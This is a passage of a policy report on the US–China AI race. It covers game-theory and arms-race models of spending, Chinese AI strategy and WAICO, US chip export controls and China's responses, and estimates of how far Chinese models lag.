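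A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) argues that private companies invest too little in large models because the benefits spill over into the wider economy. If so, rivalry might push spending closer to the right level. But developers also bear only part of the danger they create, which pushes them to invest too much. The contest model includes neither effect.

The model also assumes equal rivals, and the United States and China are far from equal. Suppose the prize is worth 800 to one country and 160 to the other. The first then spends about 111 and the second about 22. This five-to-one ratio is near the lower end of the gap that Rhodium estimates. Together they spend a third of what two equal rivals would spend on a prize of 800. They would also react differently to each other's spending. Near those amounts, the leader would add about $2 for each extra dollar the follower spent, but the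 follower would cut about 40 cents for each extra dollar the leader spent, because its chance of winning would be lower.

### Whether one country's spending drives the other's

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, modelled arms races in the first half of the twentieth century. He assumed that each country arms in response to the other. If *x* and *y* are the two countries' spending, they change over time as follows:

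d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to its rival. The numbers *a* and *b* measure how much each country's own spending holds it back, an effect Richardson called fatigue. The constants *g* and *h* cover every reason to spend that doesn't depend on the rival's budget. For Richardson these were mainly grievances, but for AI they would include expected profits.

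Spending grows without limit if *kl* is greater than *ab*, that is, if the product of the two reactions is greater than the product of the two brakes. Otherwise it settles down. Suppose both countries have a brake of 0.5 and a constant of 20. If they ignore each other, each country's spending settles at 40. With a reaction of 0.3 each settles at 100, and with 0.45 at 400. With 0.6 spending never settles, though real countries would run out of money or chips. Because *k* and *l* are multiplied together, both countries must react for spending to grow without limit. If Chinese companies paid no attention to American budgets, *l* would be 0 and spending would settle down no matter how much Americans feared falling behind.

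Rising budgets in both countries are not enough to show that either is reacting to the other, because AI products began to sell in both at about the same time, which would raise *g* and *h* together. A better test is whether each country's spending follows changes in the other's, and whether the people who set the budgets have other reasons for them.

Chinese companies did not follow the American build-up closely at first. *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* (Liu, 2025) reported a bank analyst's estimate that leading Chinese internet companies would spend about 400 billion yuan that year, a tenth of what their American peers spent. In the four quarters to mid-2026, Chinese cloud companies raised capital expenditure by 30% and American ones by 76%, according to figures from the bank Jefferies in 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026).

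Then Chinese spending jumped. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 105% more than a year earlier, while the three largest American cloud businesses spent 88% more. In the third quarter, Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan, more than it spent in all of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*.

The slow start fits the contest model, in which a distant follower holds back, and the jump looks more like Richardson's reaction. But both could have simpler causes. Chinese companies could not always get the chips they wanted, so low spending may reflect a shortage rather than a lack of interest. Tencent's figure also came with large advance payments for computing. Stan reports that Logan Wright of Rhodium expects a lack of finance to matter more than chips in the long run. A few quarters of data cannot separate these explanations. Political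 scientists who fitted Richardson's equations to American and Soviet military budgets had similar trouble with much longer records, and often found that each country's budget followed its own past more closely than it followed the other country's budget.

Commercial motives are easier to see on the American side. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028, and called this a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. Fitzgerald, who tracks how often companies mention superintelligence when they report their results, counted no mentions at Amazon or Google. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) also links the spending to demand for cloud services. Executives have reasons to talk to shareholders about profits and to officials about China, so neither audience gets a full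 account. Still, the companies raised their combined spending plans for 2026 by at least $80 billion between January and October, when they were already far ahead of China. That increase is easier to explain as competition with each other than as a response to Chinese budgets.

The rivalry has a clearer effect on governments. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need in order to slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. Chinese models had scored below American ones on tests throughout the previous year, yet people kept describing China as catching up. Qian thinks they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities. The Americans who forecast a missile gap made similar mistakes.

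American policy also changes how Chinese companies spend. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began to move parts of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips after Washington tightened its restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. The companies were reacting to the restrictions rather than to American spending.

The available evidence therefore suggests that *k* is small for American companies and uncertain for Chinese ones, while both governments respond to the rivalry when they set policy. If that is right, a Chinese promise to build fewer data centres would not persuade Amazon to build fewer. Washington would have to limit its own companies, against their commercial interests, before it could offer Beijing anything in return.

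### The costs so far

The build-up is using up the companies' cash. The four American companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Together with Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. In China, Alibaba's free cash flow for the third quarter was minus 34.5 billion yuan and Tencent's was minus 69 billion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, compared the Chinese companies to runners on a treadmill that keeps speeding up.

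Investors have started to object. The four American companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua. In Hong Kong, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu have fallen to about a tenth of their highs. Richardson would call this fatigue, and it may slow the build-up before any agreement between governments does.

But some of the spending will be hard to stop. Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, in addition to leases that have not yet begun. A company with such commitments would have to keep paying for data centres and chips during a pause. A slowdown would also reduce US economic growth. The China Finance 40 Forum team expects rising investment by American cloud providers to add nearly 1.3 percentage points to US growth in 2026, while AI investment adds less than 0.4 points in China. The longer the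 build-up continues, the more the United States stands to lose from mutual restraint, which moves its preferences towards deadlock.

The difficulty of supplying electricity is already causing delays. Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico, needs up to 2.45 gigawatts, more than the local grid could safely supply. The developers planned to generate their own power with gas turbines and diesel engines, but residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution and water use. In April 2026 the developers switched to fuel cells, which also run on gas and still need state permits. The New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit process on 23 August and let it resume on 17 September. Oracle has since warned that it will postpone payments if the delays continue, and investors have been trading the project's $18 billion of loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to Soha. Construction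 is continuing, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by the end of 2028 the site will have computing power equal to about 5.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

Local opposition has become enough of a problem for OpenAI to consider calling data centres "compute campuses", as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*. Models of a race between two countries leave out the people who live next to the data centres. These people bear much of the pollution and get only a small share of any national advantage, so China's own building gives them little reason to accept a data centre nearby.

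### Inventing a technology and spreading it

All this spending is based on the assumption that the country with the best AI will gain the most from it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the balance of power changes through general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing. These raise productivity only after many industries have adopted them, which takes decades, so the country that spreads them through its economy fastest gains the most, even if another country invented them.

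Ding's main evidence comes from earlier industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this was because it spread machine tools and standardised parts across manufacturing. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. Ding argues that Japan did not because the United States was better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy. In both cases he puts more weight on the number of ordinary engineers a country trained than on its best scientists.

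If Ding is right, the prize for coming first is smaller than the slogan "whoever wins AI wins" implies. In the RAND example, first place is worth 100 points and second place 20, and a country that accelerates alone gains 16 points before counting the danger. If second place is worth 80, because a country that comes second can still spread the technology widely, the gain falls to 4. A danger of 10 points is then enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Governments would also do better to spend more on technical colleges and on helping ordinary companies adopt AI. Some data centres would still make sense, because businesses also need computing power to run AI.

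People who expect AGI soon reply that earlier technologies could not help with their own adoption. A factory owner in 1900 needed engineers to rewire the building, while a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the engineering itself and also speed up research on its successor. A lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. The leader could also keep its best system to itself, so rivals could not adopt it. Some military uses do not depend on adoption across the economy, since one agency with a very good hacking system could do a lot of damage.

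The reply is strongest for software and cyberattacks, and weaker for hospitals and factories, where buildings, regulations and staff change slowly however good the software is. So far, the evidence seems to fit Ding's account better. Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, said in November 2026 that language models had advanced rapidly over four years but that few companies had made a profitable business out of using them. That could change quickly if AI becomes able to do the work of adoption. Lehane tried to cover both possibilities in 2025 by urging the government to protect the American lead and to make sure the country was "winning diffusion", meaning getting as much of the world as possible to build on American AI.

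## China's AI strategy: whether the rival is racing for the same prize

The Chinese government's programme for spreading AI through the economy has more precise targets than any it has set for building the most capable models. This casts doubt on the first premise of the leadership argument, that China will race whatever the United States does. China might be competing hard for something other than AGI. It might want AGI but lack the chips to build it. Or it might be racing only because the United States is, in which case its decision to race depends on what the United States does.

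### What Beijing has written

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by China's cabinet, the State Council, makes China's own argument for leading in AI. It argues that the major developed countries were all adopting AI strategies to strengthen their economies and security, so China had to seize the initiative and build a "first-mover advantage". China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

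So Americans did not invent the idea of an AI competition between nations, but China's goals in 2017 were mostly industrial. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030, with uses in factories, hospitals, cities and defence. It admitted that China lacked high-end chips and original work on core algorithms. It also promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" development and wanted China to be able to assess the security of AI systems by 2025.

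Adoption became the main goal in August 2025, when the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI Plus. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, but didn't explain how it would measure this. AI Plus lists everyday uses such as farm machinery, housekeeping and elderly care, and never mentions AGI. The risks it names, such as opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms, are mostly faults of products already in use. The South China Morning Post nevertheless saw wider ambitions in the plan's emphasis on basic model capabilities, and the State Council did ask for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

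AGI appeared seven months later in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), this was the first consequential national policy document to mention it. The mention takes up half a sentence: in EUCLERA's English translation, the planners encourage innovation in several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". They promise only feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters. They also want to manage risks over the whole life of an AI system, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

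Specialists disagree about how significant this is. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the writer Johanna Costigan points out that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to a machine with human-like intelligence. The term is also missing from the government's 2026 work report, which suggests to her that Beijing sees AGI as a worthwhile but distant goal. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. He finds its language about winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition" strikingly similar to that of the American AI Action Plan.

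*Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called the tone on AI "remarkably subdued". These judgments can all be right, because the planners call for AI in almost every part of the economy, with almost no role for AGI.

### What Chinese companies want to build

Some Chinese executives are much less reserved. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has presented a roadmap to superintelligence, and the company plans to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion). Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used Wu's announcement to argue that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

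The announcement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Wu presented the roadmap in September 2025, and Alibaba had announced the investment that February, so neither was a response to the October call for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues place the announcement shortly after that call, which makes it look like a refusal. The money is spread over three years and also pays for ordinary cloud computing. Amazon expects to spend about as much every three months in 2026. Wu was also speaking as the head of a cloud company, and customers who believe superintelligence is coming will want more computing power.

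Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has long said that he wants to create AGI. In a 2024 interview, he said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the American ban on advanced chips. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, also to build AGI. So at least two Chinese companies are sincerely pursuing it.

Chinese AI companies' aims differ from the government's. Charles Sun of Yale writes in DigiChina that the state makes some choices cheaper than others rather than telling companies which models to build. Most of its incentives reward companies for using Chinese chips. Zhipu, for example, adapted its models to Huawei's chips early because this had become a practical requirement for winning large public contracts.

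Beijing could also restrain these companies. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, says Chinese regulators tend to let new industries grow, then step in quickly once concrete problems appear, as they did in an earlier crackdown on internet companies. Beijing would therefore find it easier than Washington to hold its companies to an agreement between governments. But waiting for problems to appear would be dangerous if the first visible problem with an AI system were a catastrophe.

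### Choice or shortage

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, is the best-known advocate of the view that China is not in the race. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he argues that Beijing pursues long-term economic development, takes meaningful steps on safety, and is keen to cooperate on risks, including with the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed and promoted the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also doubt that a race to AGI is under way yet, though they think some people believe it is.

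Commercial interest explains part of the story's success. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so the two should not count as independent findings. Profiting from a claim doesn't make it false, but the lobbying means American officials would probably have heard about a Chinese race to AGI whether or not there was one.

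The opposing view is that Beijing wants to reach the frontier of AI but cannot. Chinese policymakers seem to have become more confident. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the five-year plan includes a pledge to use "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other technologies. It also quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who recalls that five years earlier Chinese policymakers mainly hoped not to fall too far behind the United States.

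On this view, China's apparent preference for adoption is largely a response to a shortage of chips. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues in DigiChina that making better chips is now an engineering problem, which the state can do little more to speed up. It can still reduce waste. By one estimate, only about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing runs in the cloud, compared with about 60% in the United States, and small separate data centres compete for the same scarce chips. Planners therefore want to pool computing power nationally and stop local officials from building data centres that nobody needs. A government would do this whether it cared only about adoption or was saving chips for a later push towards AGI.

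The release of free models is equally ambiguous evidence about whether China is racing for AGI. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download, including their American competitors. A company that expected the first AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to give away its progress. But Charles Sun thinks publishing is a sensible business strategy for a company with little computing power, because it can then compete on efficiency. A company that is behind also loses less by publishing than the leader does.

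The evidence suggests that China's government and its leading AI labs have different goals. Beijing's documents and targets mostly focus on adopting AI, while the labs want AGI and complain about a shortage of chips. It is unclear what Beijing would do if the labs had enough chips and looked likely to succeed at building it.

### How a belief in a race can create one

In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it can start one. The coordination game from the beginning of this report shows how little suspicion this takes. In that game, a country should hold back only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing will race no matter what, and a 70% chance that it will hold back if America does. Washington should then race, even though it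 thinks Beijing is probably willing to hold back.

Beijing sees the American build-up and races too, which makes Washington feel vindicated. But by this point China would look the same whether it had always meant to win or was only responding, so its build-up can't show that it would have raced anyway.

The two countries may also value first place differently. Suppose Washington values it as in the original RAND example, where accelerating alone gains a country 16 points before subtracting the danger. Suppose Beijing, like Ding, thinks a country in second place can still spread the technology through its economy, so it gains only 4 points by accelerating. If the added danger from acceleration takes 10 points from both countries, Beijing would hold back as long as Washington did. Washington would accelerate even if Beijing held back, for a net gain of 6 points. Beijing would then accelerate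 too, because it would face the danger either way and would still gain the 4 points.

Both countries end up racing in this example, though both would have preferred mutual caution. The temptation an agreement would have to address is America's. If the United States came to share China's lower estimate of the prize, neither country would gain by breaking a pact.

Chinese officials can make the same mistake about Americans. The White House's stated aim of global technological dominance gives them good reason to think the United States will race no matter what China does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the concern that China may come to feel compelled to join a race it is not yet in.

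American policy may already be changing China's AI strategy. In DigiChina, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society compares China's last two five-year plans. The earlier plan, drafted before the main American chip restrictions, treated AI and chips as part of ordinary modernisation. The new one puts more emphasis on security and control over critical technologies. That looks like a reaction to American policy, which counts against the claim that China will race whatever the United States does. But generative AI also took off between the two plans, and would have changed Chinese priorities by itself.

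### Evidence that could settle it

Some observations would favour one explanation over the other:

| | China chiefly wants adoption | China wants the frontier but lacks chips |
|---|---|---|
| New supplies of chips | Mostly run services for customers | Mostly train larger models |
| State spending on computing | Cheap access for many firms | A few huge clusters for leading labs |
| Government purchases | AI for offices, hospitals and factories | Research computing with no early commercial return |
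| Leaders' speeches to officials | Targets for use, jobs and productivity | Deadlines for AGI |
| Safety rules | Cover products that people use | Also cover powerful systems still inside labs |
| The best models | Remain free to download | Become secret as China nears the lead |

How China uses new chips is probably the most informative of these, because it shows what China does as the shortage eases. Speeches are the least informative, because governments can use them to mislead. Khrushchev's boasts about missile production misled American analysts, and a government that wanted to conceal a race could talk about using AI in care homes.

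So far, state spending on computing leans towards adoption. The planners want to lower computing costs for small and medium-sized companies. They are also interested in huge clusters, but AI Plus called for breakthroughs in building them, whereas the later five-year plan proposes only feasibility studies. Purchasing is harder to interpret. The five-year plan encourages the government to buy and lease computing power, and the Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20% price advantage for Chinese products when public bodies compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. These measures help build an independent chip industry, which China would want whether or not adoption is its priority.

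One sign points the other way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Governments guard people like this when they consider those people's knowledge strategically valuable, though they might also do so to protect commercial secrets.

An observer who expects a racing government to neglect safety could misread Chinese safety rules as a sign that China is not racing. Rules for powerful systems that labs have not yet released would suggest that Beijing takes AGI seriously and might be trying to build it. They would also suggest that Beijing sees the danger, which would make it a better partner for an agreement than a government that had never thought about AGI or its dangers.

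### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most ambitious project in international AI policy is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to Caixin (2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania. Neither the United States nor any European Union country is a member.

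SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's land and people. Their share of the world's population is closer to 40%, and more than two fifths of those people live in China.

WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. Its priorities are to train people and share technology with developing countries, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the work of the United Nations. However, it is outside the UN system, which is in slight tension with the State Council's statement in AI Plus that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. China is offering developing countries 5,000 training places, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026).

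The members also promise to reduce risks and promote safe and trustworthy AI. A Chinese foreign ministry official said in 2025 that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business's *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. But none of the announced priorities involves limiting how powerful AI becomes or inspecting anyone's data centres. At the conference where Li made his proposal, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, supported an international consortium on AI's emerging risks, but WAICO is closer to a development agency.

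It is therefore mainly a way of competing for influence, specifically over which country's AI the rest of the world adopts. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Most members have little AI technology of their own, so they may adopt Chinese standards when they accept Chinese help. The US plan to promote American AI abroad has much the same purpose.

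This competition is less dangerous than a race to AGI. A country can train Kenyan engineers without skipping safety tests, and Kenya gains from having two suppliers to choose between. WAICO also fits the view that Beijing cares a great deal about spreading AI, although a government could spread AI and pursue AGI at the same time. WAICO's founders say any state may join. Unless the United States does, WAICO cannot supply the mutual restraint that the models in this report require, because the country with the largest AI companies would be outside it.

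## US chip export controls and China's response

A country can also improve its chances in a race by slowing its rival down. The United States has tried this since October 2022 by limiting China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It can do so because the American company Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with equipment that relies on American technology.

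### The rules of 2022 to 2024

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced the aim of the chip controls three weeks before the first rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he questioned the old practice of keeping only a "relative" advantage in key technologies by staying a couple of generations ahead. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* quotes him as saying that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

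The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, gave narrower reasons when it published the rule on 7 October. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), it said China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The rule required companies to get a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or equipment for factories that made advanced chips. BIS would normally refuse a licence for equipment if a Chinese company owned the factory.

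BIS could one day conclude that it had kept the best chips away from the Chinese army, but Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead has no end point. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, describes the rules as a unilateral US attempt to freeze China's advanced chip production. Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, recommend voluntary cooperation with allies instead.

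Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips just slowly enough to be legal. Navies in the 1920s had similarly built cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton limit. In October 2023 BIS added a limit on computing power per unit of chip area, which covered both chips, according to Export Compliance Daily. To stop sales through middlemen, BIS also extended licence requirements to Chinese-owned companies anywhere and to 43 countries, the number given in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). But Chinese developers had already had a year to buy chips, and DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

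In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. The following month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It was meant to keep the most advanced AI in friendly countries and stop chips from reaching China through other countries.

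### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. At the same time, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

That April, the administration had restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had built to comply with the 2023 rule. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

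In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. An exporter could sell China at most half as many of the chips as it sold in the United States, and American customers had priority. BIS said the change was necessary for American leadership in AI, which was also Sullivan's reason for withholding chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

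Few of the chips reached Chinese data centres. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China without explaining why (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

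On 16 November BIS extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies use but do not own. BIS (2026) explained that cloud computing from data centres in third countries had made it possible to get around the limits on shipments. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, that amount is roughly what 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide, or about 760 H200s.

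Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule.

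John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the new rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Trump said the same day that selling China less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing" (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*). Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, attributes the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. If Doshi is right, the timing had little to do with Chinese progress in AI. Beijing denies the spying allegation.

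### How China has responded

China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan. The third fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two combined.

Huawei sells the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Its Ascend chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's, so Huawei connects more of them. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a Huawei system with 384 Ascends could outperform Nvidia's 72-chip system but used about four times as much electricity. By August 2026 Chinese-made chips had taken over the Chinese market, according to James. But Huawei had help from TSMC, which unknowingly made parts for its AI chips through another Chinese company until 2024. The November 2026 rule tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers.

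China has also restricted its own exports. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced the memory controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use, to the United States. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. After Trump and Xi Jinping met that autumn, both governments suspended these measures, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025).

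Smugglers supply some of the chips that Chinese companies cannot buy legally. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers to China illegally. He has pleaded not guilty.

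Other Chinese companies rent chips instead of buying them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as one of the largest customers of several American cloud companies. He also said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of this capacity was for Chinese companies. BIS had required licences for chips sold to Chinese-owned companies abroad since 2023, but its retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule left doubt about whether that requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips from non-Chinese owners.

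Chinese developers may also save computing power by distillation, which means training a model to copy another model's behaviour. US officials accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba's AI unit, among others, of doing this, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Beijing calls the US government's accusations unfounded, and Anthropic is a competitor with an interest in tighter rules. If the accusations are true, chip controls may have made the problem worse, because companies short of chips have more to gain from distillation.

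### How far behind Chinese models are

Three organisations have published figures relevant to the gap between American and Chinese AI models. Epoch AI calculates how long Chinese developers take to match the best American score on an index of many tests. Stanford University's annual AI Index uses results from a website where people choose the better of two answers from unnamed chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compares models that anyone can download with those that companies do not release for download.

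| Source | Gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford AI Index, 2025 and 2026 | 9.3% in January 2024, 1.7% in February 2025, 2.7% in March 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | 4 to 8 months between downloadable and closed models |

The Stanford percentages make the gap look smallest, partly because they are hard to interpret. The website rates chatbots the way chess organisations rate players. A lead of 2.7% on a rating of about 1,500 is 40 points, which means users prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. But users mostly ask short questions, and two models that do equally well on those can differ considerably on a programming task that takes hours.

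The British figure measures the gap between the countries only indirectly, because it sorts models by whether people can download them. It is still relevant because Chinese companies make most of the best downloadable models. All three sources depend mainly on released models, so they miss any lead American companies have inside their labs.

None of these figures covers the second half of 2026. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, which almost matched the leading American models, according to The Straits Times. A White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. Moonshot has not responded, and the Chinese government has disputed the claim. If the official is right, Kimi K3 is weak evidence that Chinese developers can manage without American chips.

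### How much of the gap comes from the controls

A rough calculation can turn chips into months. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grows at least fourfold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year. Together these make AI development about 12 times more effective each year. If China has 1/*k* of America's computing power and equally good algorithms, its lag in years is

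ln *k* / ln 12.

With a fifth of America's computing power, China would be about eight months behind, and with a tenth it would be 11 months behind. Each halving of China's computing power therefore adds only a little over three months to the American lead.

Goldman Sachs estimates that computing costs two to four times as much with Chinese chips. If Chinese companies had the same budgets but could use only those chips, they would have a half to a quarter of the computing power, and the controls would add roughly three to seven months to the gap. The real effect is probably smaller because Chinese companies also smuggle, rent and stockpile foreign chips, but it could be larger if Chinese factories can't make enough chips at any price.

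This calculation takes Chinese budgets and algorithms as given, but the controls may have changed both. Chinese companies might have spent much more if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted. The shortage may also have pushed DeepSeek and others to find cheaper training methods, which would have narrowed the gap. The United States was already ahead in 2022, and nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls. Large H200 sales would at least have shown what Chinese labs do with more chips, but Beijing's import limits prevented them.

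### Whether a longer lead leads to more caution

Amodei is the best-known supporter of chip controls among people who worry about losing control of AI. He argues that the most powerful systems will need enormous numbers of chips, which China cannot yet make. In his view, if democracies withhold their chips from China, they will have a longer lead and can use some of it to develop AI more carefully. He repeated his call for tighter controls in the 2026 essay that urged the industry to slow down.

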